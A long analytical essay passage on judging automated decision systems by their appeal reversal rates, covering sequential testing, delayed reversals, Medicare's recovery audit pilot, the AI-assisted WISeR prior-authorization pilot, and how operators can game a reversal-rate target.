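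Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that can reach a decision after any observation. Suppose the city wants to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%, with a 5% risk of being wrong in either case. After auditors have checked *n* random decisions and found *k* mistakes, the city calculates how much better a 3% error rate explains the results than a 1% error rate does:

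*L* = (0.03/0.01)ᵏ × (0.97/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Auditing continues until *L* either falls to 1/19, which permits expansion, or reaches 19, which stops the pilot. (19 is 95% divided by 5%.) Each correct decision lowers *L* by about 2%, so 145 correct decisions in a row permit expansion. Each mistake triples *L*, which adds about 54 to the number of correct decisions required. Four mistakes among the first 70 decisions would stop the pilot.

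In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally small risks needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test. The city would need about 520 decisions for an audit of fixed size, but between 200 and 300 on average with Wald's test if the true error rate were 1% or 3%. A system with an error rate of 2% could pass or fail, so the city should consider that when choosing the two rates.

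The test is much slower if the city sees only reversals. At System A's 8%, error rates of 1% and 3% produce reversal rates of 0.08% and 0.24%. Each reversal still triples *L*, but each decision without a reversal lowers *L* by only 0.16%. The city would need about 1,840 decisions without a reversal to expand, and each reversal, including a wrongful one, would add almost 690 to that number. If the true error rate were 1% and reviewers made no wrongful reversals, the test would take about 3,700 decisions on average.

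The 5% risk also depends on the 8% figure being right. If only 3% of mistakes ended in a reversal, a system with a 3% error rate would have a reversal rate of 0.09%. That is close to what the city expects from a system with a 1% error rate, so the test would approve the bad system about nine times in ten.

### Checking the figures every week

Wald chose his limits so that the operator could check them after every decision. An ordinary significance test allows for only one look at the data. An operator that repeats it every week during a 90-day pilot has a dozen chances to get a good result by luck, and can expand the system the first time this happens.

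In 1974, the British statistician Klim McPherson showed that testing a medical trial's accumulating data ten times raises a 5% risk of a false positive to nearly 20% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each look brings the overall risk back to 5%. McPherson also advised researchers to state the number and timing of the looks in advance, and medical trials now routinely use stopping boundaries based on the same idea. The minimum number of errors established by reversals needs no such correction.

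Software companies already use sequential tests as deployment gates. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes canary testing, in which a company randomly assigns some users to a new version of its software and blocks the release if that version performs significantly worse. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix has caught bugs before they reached all users by continuously monitoring such tests.

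These gates have two advantages over one based on appeals. The software logs its own errors, so the company doesn't depend on users to report them, and the logs arrive almost immediately, while appeals can take months. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that multi-stage inspection becomes very difficult or impossible when each test takes a long time, and gives the example of food safety tests that take two or three days.

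### Reversals that arrive after the pilot

Suppose that half of all eventual reversals arrive within 60 days of the decision, half of the rest arrive in the next 60 days, and so on. After *t* days, the operator has seen this share of the eventual reversals:

1 − 0.5^(*t*/60)

If a 90-day pilot produces the same number of decisions each day, those decisions are between 0 and 90 days old when it ends. The share averaged over those ages is only 38%.

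On the last day of the housing pilot, the city would expect to have seen about four of the eventual 10 reversals. Those four are 2% of the 200 stops, which is within the 3% budget. If the city expanded the next day, it would probably find out about two months later that the pilot had exceeded its budget.

The delay can also make a system appear to improve. The table assumes that the software is equally accurate throughout the pilot.

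| When the software stopped the payment | Share of eventual reversals seen by day 90 | Reversal rate seen on day 90 | Eventual reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 58% | 2.9% | 5% |
| Days 31–60 | 40% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Days 61–90 | 15% | 0.8% | 5% |

An official could easily, and wrongly, conclude from the third column that the engineers had fixed something. To avoid this, the city should group decisions by the date they were made and compare the groups only at the same age. On day 90, for example, it could compare stops from the first month with stops from the second by counting only reversals within 30 days of each decision.

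Some operators instead divide the reversals they made this month by the decisions they made this month. This works if volume is steady, but not if the system is expanding. With the same delays, if the number of decisions doubled every 60 days, the calculated rate would settle at half the true rate. Faster growth would lower it further, making the system seem safer. Delayed appeals also caused problems for Medicare's recovery audits.

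A go rule should therefore be applied only once the cohorts are mature, meaning that nearly all of their reversals have arrived. A stop rule can be applied earlier. With these delays, the city would have seen 69% of the eventual reversals 60 days after the pilot ended, and 90% after about 160 days. A 90-day pilot would then take more than eight months, including the wait. The city could keep the software running on the same small scale while it waited.

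Real delays don't follow such a smooth curve. Almost nobody wins an appeal on the day of the decision, so the city might see less than 38% by day 90. But deadlines limit the wait. If people had 30 days to object and caseworkers had to answer within 60, every case would be mature after 90 days unless the city accepted late objections or allowed a further appeal.

An operator that doesn't want to wait could estimate the eventual number of reversals by dividing the early count by the share of reversals it expects to have seen so far. Four reversals divided by 0.38 is about 10.5, which is close to the true 10. But with only four reversals, the 95% confidence interval for the eventual total runs from about 3 to 27, or 1.5% to 13.5% of the stops. The correction also assumes that people contest and caseworkers respond as quickly as they did in the past, and a new system could easily change both.

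Delay weakens the rule of three in the same way. If only 38% of eventual reversals arrive by the end of a 90-day pilot, the chance that a mistake has shown up as a reversal by then falls from 8% to about 3%. For a pilot with no reversals in 2,000 decisions, the upper limit on the error rate then rises from 1.9% to 5%. Auditors don't have to wait for anyone to object, so they could start checking decisions on the first day.

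### Harms too rare for a pilot to detect

A pilot can miss mistakes that are rare but terrible. Suppose that one in every 10,000 decisions leads to a wrongful eviction. A pilot of 2,000 decisions would then have an 82% chance of including none. If the city went on to make a million decisions with the same software, it would cause about 100 wrongful evictions.

Even if the city detected every eviction, finding none in 2,000 decisions would only show that the rate is below about one in 670. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the city would need 30,000 decisions without an eviction. If it relied on reversals to detect evictions, and only 8% of eviction cases were reversed, it would need 375,000 decisions. The true figure could be higher than 8%, because people fight harder when their home is at stake, or lower, because evicted people may no longer receive the city's letters.

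A random audit doesn't solve this problem, since auditors can't find an eviction that hasn't happened yet. The city could check court records for everyone in the pilot, so that the pilot at least wouldn't depend on appeals. It could also require a caseworker to approve any stop for a tenant who is behind on rent. If caseworkers were reasonably good at spotting mistakes, this would reduce the risk without the city having to measure it first.

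A single severe case is more informative than the absence of one. If the true rate of evictions were one in 10,000, a pilot of 2,000 decisions would have only an 18% chance of including even one. One eviction would therefore be a good reason to pause and investigate, though not proof that the rate is higher.

### Groups too small to measure

A pilot that is large enough overall can still be too small for particular groups. If a group makes up 5% of the people in a pilot of 2,000 decisions, about 100 decisions concern its members. If a perfect audit found no mistakes in those 100, the group's error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the operator only knew that none of the 100 had been reversed, and each mistake had an 8% chance of leading to a reversal, the error rate could be as high as 37.5%.

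The numbers are worse for the housing pilot, where only about 10 of the 200 stops would concern such a group. The rule of three doesn't work for so few cases, but Carter and Woolson's exact formula does. If auditors checked all 10 stops and found no mistakes, the long-run error rate for the group could still be 26%.

The overall error rate can be low even if the rate for a group this small is high. If the software were wrong in 20% of decisions about the group and 1% of decisions about everyone else, its overall error rate would be just under 2%, within the city's 3% limit.

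The city can get more information about a small group by auditing more of the decisions about its members. To show that the group's error rate is below 1%, auditors would have to check 300 of these decisions and find no mistakes. The pilot would need 6,000 decisions to include that many, unless the city deliberately recruited more people from the group. If the city relied on reversals at the 8% rate instead, the pilot would need 75,000 decisions.

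Regulatory guidance similarly advises drug companies not to calculate a side effect's frequency from voluntary reports. When people report a side effect that didn't appear in trials, companies use the rule of three to estimate its frequency instead. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to groups defined by age or gender. The rule can make a side effect seem more common than it is, as the review acknowledges, but that is the safer error for a go rule.

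### Finding harmed groups from individual reports

Voluntary reports can still reveal that a system harms some people more than others. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can uncover harms, but that someone has to aggregate them before anyone can act on them. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to aggregate reports as they come in.

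The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system. Suppose that tenants over 70 receive 5% of the city's stops but file 20% of the objections, so they are overrepresented by a factor of four. Either the software makes more mistakes about them or they object more readily, and it's impossible to tell which from the objections alone.

The city therefore has to make an assumption. Let β be the factor by which the group is overrepresented. Let *b* be the most by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. Dai and colleagues prove that

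relative risk ≥ β / *b*

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If older tenants file at most twice as many objections per mistake as the average tenant, the software makes mistakes about them at least twice as often as average.

A second result estimates the group's actual rate of harm, but requires more assumptions. Let *t* be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and *f* the rate at which unharmed members do, each divided by the average reporting rate in the whole population. Then

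rate of harm ≥ (β − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

as long as *t* is larger than *f*. With β = 1.5, *t* = 2 and *f* = 1, at least half of the group has been harmed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can't estimate *t* and *f* from the reports alone, so this formula is mainly useful for judging how serious a result might be.

The operator can use a series of imaginary bets to test whether a group is overrepresented by more than a chosen β. For each group, a gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money unless the overrepresentation exceeds β. If it doesn't, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $290 is at most one in 290. If the operator flags a group only when the money reaches that amount, the chance of wrongly flagging any of 29 groups is at most 10%, however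 often the operator checks. Wald's *L* has the same property and can be read as the gambler's money.

Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β between 2 and 3, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 to 80 reports, a count reached between 23 March and 5 April 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 by mid-May, around the time that regulators authorised the vaccine for ages 12 to 15. Studies later confirmed that young men were the most affected group, so the test might have found the problem sooner.

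The test was easier, however, because Dai and colleagues already knew to look at myocarditis. In practice, someone would have had to suspect it from individual cases. They also had to estimate each group's share of vaccinations by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. And although 61 reports is a small number, they came from a national vaccination campaign, while the housing pilot produced only 40 contests in total.

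Their second experiment used real mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated the complaints, since no such reporting system existed. They looked for groups in which lenders refused people with healthy debt levels unusually often. With β set to 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of about 400 to 640 complaints, depending on who complained. In the groups it flagged, lenders refused financially healthy applicants 65–70% more often than average. With β at 1.8, the first alarm took about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had a relative risk of only 1.05 on average.

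The simulation varied how readily people complained according to their debts, but not directly according to their age, race or sex. It therefore provides little evidence about groups that rarely complain, which are the hardest for the method to detect. In the earlier example, people who struggle with official letters received half of the stops and suffered 20 of the 30 mistakes, but filed only two of the seven objections, so the test would never flag them. The test also wouldn't flag any group if a system harmed every group equally, because none would be overrepresented. It can therefore support a rule for halting deployment, but not one for approving it.

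The method can also help decide whether to stop a pilot for problems other than discrimination. Dai and colleagues point out that the groups don't have to be demographic, and could be people who received different batches of a medicine. The city could group its tenants by the payroll company that reported their income. If one company had recorded bonuses as monthly pay, the tenants whose income it reported might file far more than their share of the objections, and the city could find the fault without waiting for a caseworker to notice the pattern.

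It would still need a larger pilot. Suppose the city tests 10 payroll companies with β set to 2 and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm. If one company's employees received 5% of the stops and filed 20% of the objections, even an ideal series of bets would need about 105 objections on average to flag the company. At the housing pilot's contest rate of 20%, that many objections would require more than 500 stopped payments and a pilot of over 5,000 people.

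## Two Medicare pilots: recovery audits and AI prior authorization

Medicare's recovery audit pilot, which ran from 2005 to 2008, had enough cases to measure a reversal rate. Its contractors issued 525,133 findings that Medicare had overpaid hospitals and doctors. CMS counted how many of these findings the hospitals and doctors appealed and how many appeals they won. But the reversal rate was still rising when CMS first published it, and Congress had already made the programme permanent. A second pilot began in January 2026 and uses AI to review requests for treatment in six states. CMS does not appear to have published any appeal figures for it.

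### Contractors paid from what they recovered

Medicare receives over 1.2 billion claims a year and pays most of them without anyone looking at the medical records. In 2003 Congress told CMS to test whether private companies could find overpayments afterwards and recover them. CMS's evaluation of the test, *The Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* (2008), covers three main contractors: Connolly Consulting in New York, HealthDataInsights (HDI) in Florida and PRG-Schultz (PRG) in California. CMS paid them only a share of the improper payments they corrected. By March 2008, these companies and some smaller contractors had collected $993 million, and fees came to $187 million.

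The contractors reviewed claims in two ways. In an automated review, software searched for clear violations, such as two colonoscopies for the same patient on the same day. In a complex review, the contractor requested the medical record for a suspicious claim, and its staff decided whether the payment was correct. The contractors did 489,759 complex reviews and collected an overpayment after 160,911 of them, which suggests that roughly 70% of the 525,133 findings came from automated review. CMS's tables don't separate appeals by type of review, so we can't tell from them whether the software or the staff made more mistakes.

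A hospital that disagreed with a finding had 120 days to appeal. The first appeal went to the company that normally processed Medicare claims in the area, so the audit contractor did not judge its own work. The hospital could then appeal to a second reviewer, and after that to an administrative law judge.

### How the appeal figures matured

CMS updated its figures in September 2008 and January 2009, in reports with the same title as the evaluation, and again in 2010.

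| Appeals counted up to | Contest rate | Reversal share | Overall reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2008 | 14.0% | 33.3% | 4.6% |
| 30 June 2008 | 19.6% | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| 31 August 2008 | 22.5% | 34.0% | 7.6% |
| March 2010 (new counting rules) | 12.7% | 64.4% | 8.2% |

The first count of overturned findings came much too early. The three main contractors had collected 47% of their money in the three months before it, so the deadline for appealing many of those findings had not passed. CMS estimated that hospitals and doctors could still file first appeals over claims worth $255 million, yet it stressed that "only" 4.6% of findings had been overturned. Five months later the rate was about two thirds higher, though the pilot had ended and the contractors' work had not changed.

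The reversal share then rose from 34% to 64.4% while the overall reversal rate barely moved. The way CMS counted appeals explains at least part of the rise, so later appeals may not have been much stronger. The 118,051 "claims" appealed by August 2008 are the sum of the appeals at each level, so a hospital that took one claim to three levels added three to the total. Only 88,721 were first-level appeals. If each of the 40,115 reversals concerned a different claim, hospitals and doctors had won about 45% of the claims they appealed, and the contest rate was about 17%. The total also included some undecided appeals, which lowered the reversal share further.

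Another counting change hid a large increase in Part A reversals. Until the January 2009 update, HDI's appeals over doctors' bills and similar claims (Part B) were counted by the line, while its findings were counted by the claim. After CMS corrected this, HDI's Part B findings recorded as reversed fell from 21,232 to 16,578. Over the same two months, reversals of all contractors' findings about hospital and other institutional claims (Part A) rose from 10,630 to 18,586, or from 3.9% to 6.8% of those findings. Some of that rise may also be due to better counting, since CMS had added data from the body that tracks higher-level appeals. The overall share of findings reversed rose only from 6.8% to 7.6%, so an official who watched that figure alone would have missed both changes.

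CMS also compared the auditors with its ordinary claims processors, and the reversal share and the overall rate again ranked the two in opposite order. Hospitals and doctors appealed 4.0% of the processors' denials and won 59% of those appeals, for an overall reversal rate of 2.3%. In the first count for the recovery auditors, the reversal share was lower (33.3%), but the overall rate was twice as high (4.6%). The comparison is rough because many of the processors' denials came before payment, while the auditors were demanding money back.

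### The contractor with the fewest reversals

The programme's average concealed large differences between the three companies. These are the figures up to August 2008:

| Contractor | Findings | Contest rate | Reversal share | Overall reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connolly | 110,635 | 9.1% | 54.1% | 4.9% |
| HDI | 239,205 | 28.8% | 41.0% | 11.8% |
| PRG | 175,293 | 17.4% | 16.8% | 2.9% |

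A gate with a 10% limit, like the one CMS later applied to contractors' first-level reversals, would have passed the programme as a whole but stopped HDI. The spread doesn't prove that HDI made four times as many mistakes as PRG, because different hospitals appealed and different companies decided the first appeals. CMS also could not match 8,617 appeals to a contractor, but even if all the successful ones had concerned PRG, PRG's overall rate would have been only 3.7%.

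PRG's low rate was misleading for claims from rehabilitation hospitals. PRG had denied 5,237 of these claims on the grounds that the patients could have had their therapy somewhere less intensive. The California Hospital Association objected that PRG was misreading Medicare's criteria. In September 2007 CMS paused these reviews and had an independent reviewer check a sample. CMS concluded that its contractors in California were applying the policy inconsistently, trained them, and told PRG to review all the denied claims again. PRG reversed 1,454 of the denials, or 28%, and CMS refunded $14 million.

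CMS listed this refund separately from the $46 million that hospitals and doctors had won back on appeal by March 2008. Adding the 1,454 claims to PRG's reversals would raise its overall rate to about 3.8%, still the lowest of the three. But if PRG's second review was right, it had wrongly denied more than a quarter of one type of claim, and the overall rate would not show this.

More appeals might not have solved this problem. The companies CMS had to train included those that decided first- and second-level appeals and the one that checked the auditors' accuracy. If they had all misread the criteria the same way PRG did, they would have upheld its mistakes. A trade association exposed the problem because it could compare cases from many hospitals and dispute the interpretation itself.

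CMS noted that hospitals and doctors sometimes don't appeal a finding they disagree with because of the effort and cost, so it hired AdvanceMed to check random samples of each contractor's findings. AdvanceMed was still preparing its cumulative accuracy report in April 2008, after the pilot had ended. CMS also required contractors to get its approval before examining more than 10 medical records for a new type of review. Ten records are too few to measure an error rate, but they may be enough to reveal that a contractor has misunderstood a rule.

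### An expansion that did not wait for the pilot

The 2003 law required CMS to report to Congress within six months of the pilot's end and to recommend whether extending it would be cost-effective. In December 2006, before receiving that report, Congress ordered CMS to take the programme nationwide by January 2010. By the end of December 2006, the three main contractors had collected about $75 million, less than 8% of what they would collect by the end of the pilot. CMS's first full evaluation, which gave an overall reversal rate of 4.6%, came a year and a half later. Congress had already ordered the expansion, so the reversal rate could only help justify it.

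The pilot still improved the permanent programme. The original contractors had to return their fee only if a hospital won at the first level of appeal, because CMS had feared that no company would bid if it might have to repay fees years later. Hospitals and doctors worried that this rewarded inaccurate findings. In the permanent programme, contractors had to return the fee if they lost at any level. CMS also required each contractor to employ a physician as medical director, limited how many records it could request, and promised to publish its accuracy score.

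### The backlog after 2010

The national programme's worst appeals problem was a surge in appeals and late decisions, which a reversal rate does not measure. In *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that appeals to administrative law judges rose from 41,733 in fiscal year 2010 to 432,534 in 2014. About two thirds of the increase came from disputes over hospital and other inpatient stays. In 2014, judges missed the general 90-day deadline in 96% of their decisions. These figures cover all appeals in traditional Medicare, so recovery audits were only part of the cause.

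In August 2014 CMS offered to pay hospitals 68% of the disputed amount if they dropped their appeals over whether patients should have been admitted. Hospitals settled roughly 300,000 claims this way. These settlements are hard to include in a reversal count because CMS offered the same percentage for strong and weak cases, so a settlement doesn't show whether the auditor was right. Counting all of them as reversals, or none, would misrepresent how often the auditors were wrong. The settlement also didn't end the backlog of appeals, and in 2018 a federal court ordered the health department to clear it by the end of fiscal year 2022.

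The pilot gave some warning of this. Between March and August 2008, first-level appeals of its findings rose by 29%, but appeals to judges rose from 463 to 5,357. Better counting may explain part of that jump. The pilot also showed what type of dispute to expect, since 41% of the money recovered from inpatient hospitals concerned patients who the auditors said needed care but not a hospital admission. An official planning how many judges to hire should have paid more attention to these numbers than to the overall reversal rate, because that rate could stay at 8% while the number of hearings grew tenfold.

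But no one could have predicted the size of the backlog from the pilot's figures. The three original states received about a quarter of Medicare payments, so multiplying the pilot's appeals to judges by four gives a nationwide estimate of only about 21,000. Even if several times as many appeals were still to come, the total would be far below the 2014 figure.

Several things had changed by then. HHS, the health department, told GAO that its agencies had stepped up their efforts to find improper payments and that hospitals and doctors had become more willing to appeal. Hospitals may also have had more money at stake. During the pilot, CMS waived a filing deadline so that a hospital that lost payment for an admission could still bill for some outpatient services, but CMS did not know whether it could keep the waiver. Without it, a hospital could lose almost all payment for the stay and would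 have more reason to appeal. The admission rules also changed in October 2013, when Medicare began generally paying for a hospital admission if the doctor expected the patient to stay for at least two midnights. The published totals aren't detailed enough to determine how much each change contributed.

### An AI pilot paid by the denial

CMS's current pilot is called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to request approval for certain services if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. The services include steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician has to review every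 denial. CMS plans to run the pilot through 2031.

For each denial, CMS pays the company a quality-adjusted share of the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in the region. The company gets nothing if the denial is overturned on resubmission or appeal. This is stricter than the recovery audit pilot, in which contractors kept their fee if they lost at a higher level of appeal. However, the company is still paid for a wrong denial that nobody resubmits or appeals.

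CMS argues that the companies have good reason to decide correctly the first time, because they are paid at most once per patient for each service and must cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits their decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. If a company issued 20% more denials and lost 10% of its pay for poor quality, it would still earn 8% more, as long as the extra denials stood and CMS took no further action.

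### Corrections outside the appeal count

A doctor whose request is denied can resubmit it as often as she likes and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician at the company. A formal appeal is much less convenient because it concerns a denied claim, so it normally comes after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay. Most people would presumably try resubmission first, and many patients would not risk having the treatment without approval.

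Early figures from Texas suggest that an appeal count could miss many later approvals. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which cites the Washington Post, the state's contractor initially approved about 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after a physician's review. About 22% of requests were therefore approved only after that review, and about 16% remained unapproved.

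Suppose that 16 of those 160 final denials lead to formal appeals and eight succeed. The overall reversal rate would be 5%. But if CMS counted every change after an initial refusal, it would find 228 changes among 380 refusals, or 60%. The same decisions could therefore look safe or alarming, depending on whether CMS starts counting at the final denial or the initial refusal.

The 60% would not be an error rate either, because some doctors may have left out a document and supplied it later. It's also unclear whether the 220 requests had been denied. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission". The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR’s Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition* explains that the AI system can flag a request, which then goes to a clinician. If the physician's review was this routine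 second step, the 220 doctors may never have received a denial, and the later approvals would measure how often clinicians approved requests the software had flagged. That rate would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show how often the pilot wrongly refused treatment.

CMS could resolve this by recording the result of each stage for every request, with the reason for any change. It would also need to audit a sample of the requests that doctors abandoned after a denial.

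### Missing letters and automatic approvals

EFF released about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September 2026. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The records describe several failures that would make a reversal rate look better.

CMS wrote to the contractor Zyter on 27 February after learning that it had sent no decision letters in Arizona, Hanson reports in Newsweek's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Zyter replied that the problems were technical, had not affected its clinical reviews, and were over by the end of February. Without letters, the contest rate in Arizona would have been close to zero even if every denial had been wrong. In Washington, CMS asked Virtix Health about blank or incomplete letters.

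Ohio had the opposite problem. About a month before the launch, its contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve all requests until the software was ready. While it approved everything, there were no denials to reverse, so a gate based on reversals would have given this untested system a perfect result.

The reversal rate also leaves out delays, because a patient who is still waiting has no decision to contest and is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. On 6 February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete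 now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

The records also show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. These figures are a good reason for an audit, but they don't establish that the denials were wrong. CMS chose these services because it believed doctors often provided them unnecessarily, so even an accurate system could have a high denial rate. Hanson also notes that CMS's letters to the contractors don't establish whether patients lost care they needed.

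CMS responded to problems during this period in ways that did not depend on a reversal rate. It demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. In April it postponed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare.

### Requests that doctors no longer make

WISeR also affects treatments that nobody requests. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states compared with other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data include patients not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

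This is good evidence that the pilot reduced treatment. If the missing treatments were mostly useless, the reduction is a success. But some doctors may have stopped offering helpful treatments to avoid the paperwork. Their patients would have no denial to contest, and an audit of denied requests would miss them. To detect this harm, researchers would have to compare the health of similar patients in pilot and non-pilot states.

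The mix of requests has also changed. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* states that providers with an average approval rate of 80% or higher were told on 1 June 2026 that they qualified for a one-year exemption. This saves work for providers who rarely make unjustified requests, but it makes the figures before and after hard to compare. Suppose half of all requests come from providers with a 90% approval rate and half from providers with a 60% rate. The overall denial rate is 25%. Once the first group is exempt, it rises to 40%, even though the system treats the remaining requests as before. The contest rate and reversal share could also change, because the remaining providers may submit weaker requests or be less used to disputing denials.

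### Missing appeal data and uncertain funding

In June 2026, Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for the pilot's appeal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, and the percentage of denied requests that eventually lead to a paid claim, in a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026). The last figure would include successful resubmissions as well as appeals. CMS does not appear to have published any of these figures. Even if it had, figures from the first months would be a poor guide to the final reversal rate, because patients may have treatment long after a denial and appeal even later.

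CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in future years. EFF found a planning document from June 2025, six months before the launch, that lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. These would be riskier than the current services because a delay of a few days could do serious harm.

Congress could end the pilot first. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect, which gave opponents a way to force a vote. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. The House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill in June that would have cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that kept the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and as of early December there were no reports that Congress had decided whether to fund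 WISeR after that.

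## What happens when the reversal rate becomes a target

WISeR's contractors lose their fee when an appeal overturns a denial, which gives them reason to decide carefully but also to want to avoid appeals. A deployment gate based on reversals would give an operator the same mixed motives, since it could pass by making fewer mistakes or by keeping more of its mistakes from being reversed.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials rely on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

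A reversal rate is vulnerable when it becomes a target because it depends on how often people contest mistakes and how often they win, as well as on how often the system is wrong. The operator influences the first two through its letters, forms, deadlines and reviewers.

### Six ways to lower the rate

In the housing pilot, caseworkers restored 10 of the 200 stopped payments, and the city's 3% limit allows six. The engineers would have to eliminate 12 of the 30 wrong stops to meet the limit through accuracy alone, but the caseworkers could meet it by rejecting four more objections. A manager telling caseworkers to be "more consistent" might be enough to cause those rejections, without anyone cheating.

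| Method | What it changes | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage contests with vague letters or long forms | Contest rate | Random audit of uncontested decisions; number of people who start the form but never send it |
| Delay rulings until after the count | Share of reversals that arrive in time | Reversals grouped by the date of the original decision; age of open cases |
| Grant fewer contests | Reversal share | Outside reviewers' rulings on a random sample of rejected contests |
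| Settle before anyone logs a contest | Number of contests and reversals counted | First and final outcome of every decision |
| Narrow what people may contest | Contest rate, if the denominator is all decisions | Share of decisions open to contest; complaints that arrive by other routes |
| Choose easy pilot sites or users | Error rate, but only in the pilot | Comparison of the pilot group with everyone the system will cover |

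Delaying reversals can greatly lower the rate measured in a pilot. In the earlier example, the city had seen only about four of the eventual 10 reversals when its 90-day pilot ended. If the caseworkers had fallen behind and reversals had taken twice as long, it would have seen about two.

Early settlement is harder to fault because it helps the person who objected. Suppose a caseworker phones people as soon as they ask for a form, and restores five of the 10 payments before anyone has officially contested a stop. The recorded reversal rate falls to 2.5%, and five people get their rent money sooner. The city shouldn't discourage this, but it should compare the first and final outcomes of every stop so that these five still count as reversals.

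If the city narrows what people may contest, the effect on the reversal rate depends on the denominator. Suppose it decides that nobody can dispute income figures supplied by an employer, which rules out contests for half of the 200 stops and cuts reversals from 10 to 5. That is 2.5% of all stops, but still 5% of the 100 stops open to contest. An operator that publishes only the 2.5% figure appears to have halved its problem.

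Choosing an easy pilot site is the only one of these methods that could go undetected in a perfect audit. In a district where most tenants have a single employer and a fixed salary, the software might be wrong in 6% of its stops instead of 15%. Both the audit and the reversal rate would correctly show an improvement, but it would disappear when the city added districts where people have irregular pay.

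The target also penalises an operator for making contesting easier. If the city rewrote its letters so that more people recognised mistakes, and reversals rose from 10 to 15, it would be further over its limit despite correcting more errors. An official who understood this might reasonably leave the letters alone until the pilot was over.

Agarwal and colleagues note that the organisation being measured controls almost every choice that determines whether a check finds a problem, including when to stop counting, how to handle duplicate cases and how readily to grant appeals. They want someone outside the organisation to set these choices in advance. They also say the organisation has to explain any fall in the reversal count, which they never treat as an improvement in itself.

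### The UK's 80% measure

In 2017 campaigners accused the UK's benefits department, DWP, of having a target for rejecting objections. A freedom of information request had asked how DWP judged its handling of mandatory reconsiderations, the internal reviews that come before a tribunal appeal. *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration*, a discussion on the rightsnet forum, reproduces the reply, in which DWP gave two key measures of "Mandatory Reconsideration (MR) performance". One was to clear 90% of cases on time, and the other was that "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". In the year to March 2017, DWP cleared 70.2% on time and upheld 87.5%.

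A former judge, Sir Henry Brooke, called this target an outrageous interference with the rule of law, according to The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%*. Welfare advisers on the forum disagreed about what the target meant. Some thought it was a quota of people for reviewers to turn down. Others thought it was a check on the staff who made the first decisions, who were probably doing reasonably well if impartial reviewers agreed with them at least 80% of the time.

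DWP gave the second explanation in a later reply quoted in the forum discussion. It described the 80% as an indicator of the quality of original decisions and denied that reviewers had any target. In *Social Security Benefits* (Newton, 2017), the minister told Parliament that there had "never been" such a target. She said the department had used the figure only to find areas where initial decisions might be poor, so that it could investigate them.

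This is plausible. Reviewers changed 12.5% of the decisions and could have changed 20% without missing the target, so they didn't have to reject good cases to meet it that year. Investigating an area with unusually high reversals is also a sensible use of the figure, and is close to a stop rule.

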